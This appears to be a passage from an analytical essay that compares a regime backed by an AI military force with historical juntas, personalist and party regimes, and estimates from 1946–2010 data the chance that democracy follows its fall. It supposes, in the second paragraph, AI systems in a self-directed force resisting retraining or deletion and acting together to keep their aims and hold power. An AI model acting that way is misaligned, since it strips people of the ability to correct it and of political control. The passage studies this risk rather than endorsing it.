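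If several commanders had to agree before the force could act, they would be more like a junta. The juntas that withdrew would then help predict what the commanders might quarrel about, such as an economic crisis or the succession, but would be less useful for predicting whether they would withdraw, because these commanders would have no army of their own to return to.

If people would retrain or delete the AI systems in a self-directed force after regaining control, the systems' incentives would be closest to those of party officials in Geddes's model, who get nothing once their party loses office and so never choose to leave. Unlike a strongman, the force would not fear prison or want to make its son president, and unlike a junta, it would have no profession to return to. The comparison with party officials also assumes that the systems would try to keep their present aims and could act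 together to protect them.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that democracy would follow the fall of a regime with an AI force. If she classifies it as a military regime, her estimate will be about 62%, the share of fallen military regimes that gave way to democracy between 1946 and 2010. If she classifies it as personalist because it has a single commander, her estimate will be about 36%, and if she classifies it as a party regime, it will be just under 45%. Her choice between the military and personalist categories changes the estimate by 26 percentage points without any new information about the AI force.

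Both figures also apply only once the regime has fallen. To find the chance that it falls within 30 years and gives way to democracy, she has to multiply each figure by the chance that it falls in that time. The table does this for yearly rates of 13%, which is about the share of military regimes that fall in a given year, and 1%, an invented rate for a regime with a very reliable force.

| Chance of falling each year | Democracy follows 62% of falls | Democracy follows 36% of falls |
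|---|---|---|
| 13% | 61% | 35% |
| 1% | 16% | 9% |

If the regime has a 13% chance of falling each year, it is almost certain to fall within 30 years, so the chance of democracy depends mostly on the comparison group. At 1% a year, it has only about a 26% chance of falling in that time, and democracy is unlikely with either group. The yearly rate therefore matters more than the choice between 62% and 36%, and nobody knows what that rate would be for an AI force.

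Neither percentage is a forecast for AI forces. The 62% largely reflects officers who arranged elections and then returned to their army, whereas the commanders of an AI force might have no army to return to. It also covers some regimes that mixed military and personal rule, not just pure juntas. The 36% comes from a group in which former officers ruled for only a little over half of the years and civilians ruled for the rest. Soldiers in that group could also refuse to fight for their rulers, unlike reliably obedient machines.

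No regime in the data had an AI force, so the data can't show how much these differences matter. For a self-directed force, it is unclear even which event to count, because people might remove its civilian president and hold a free election while the AI systems still held decisive power.
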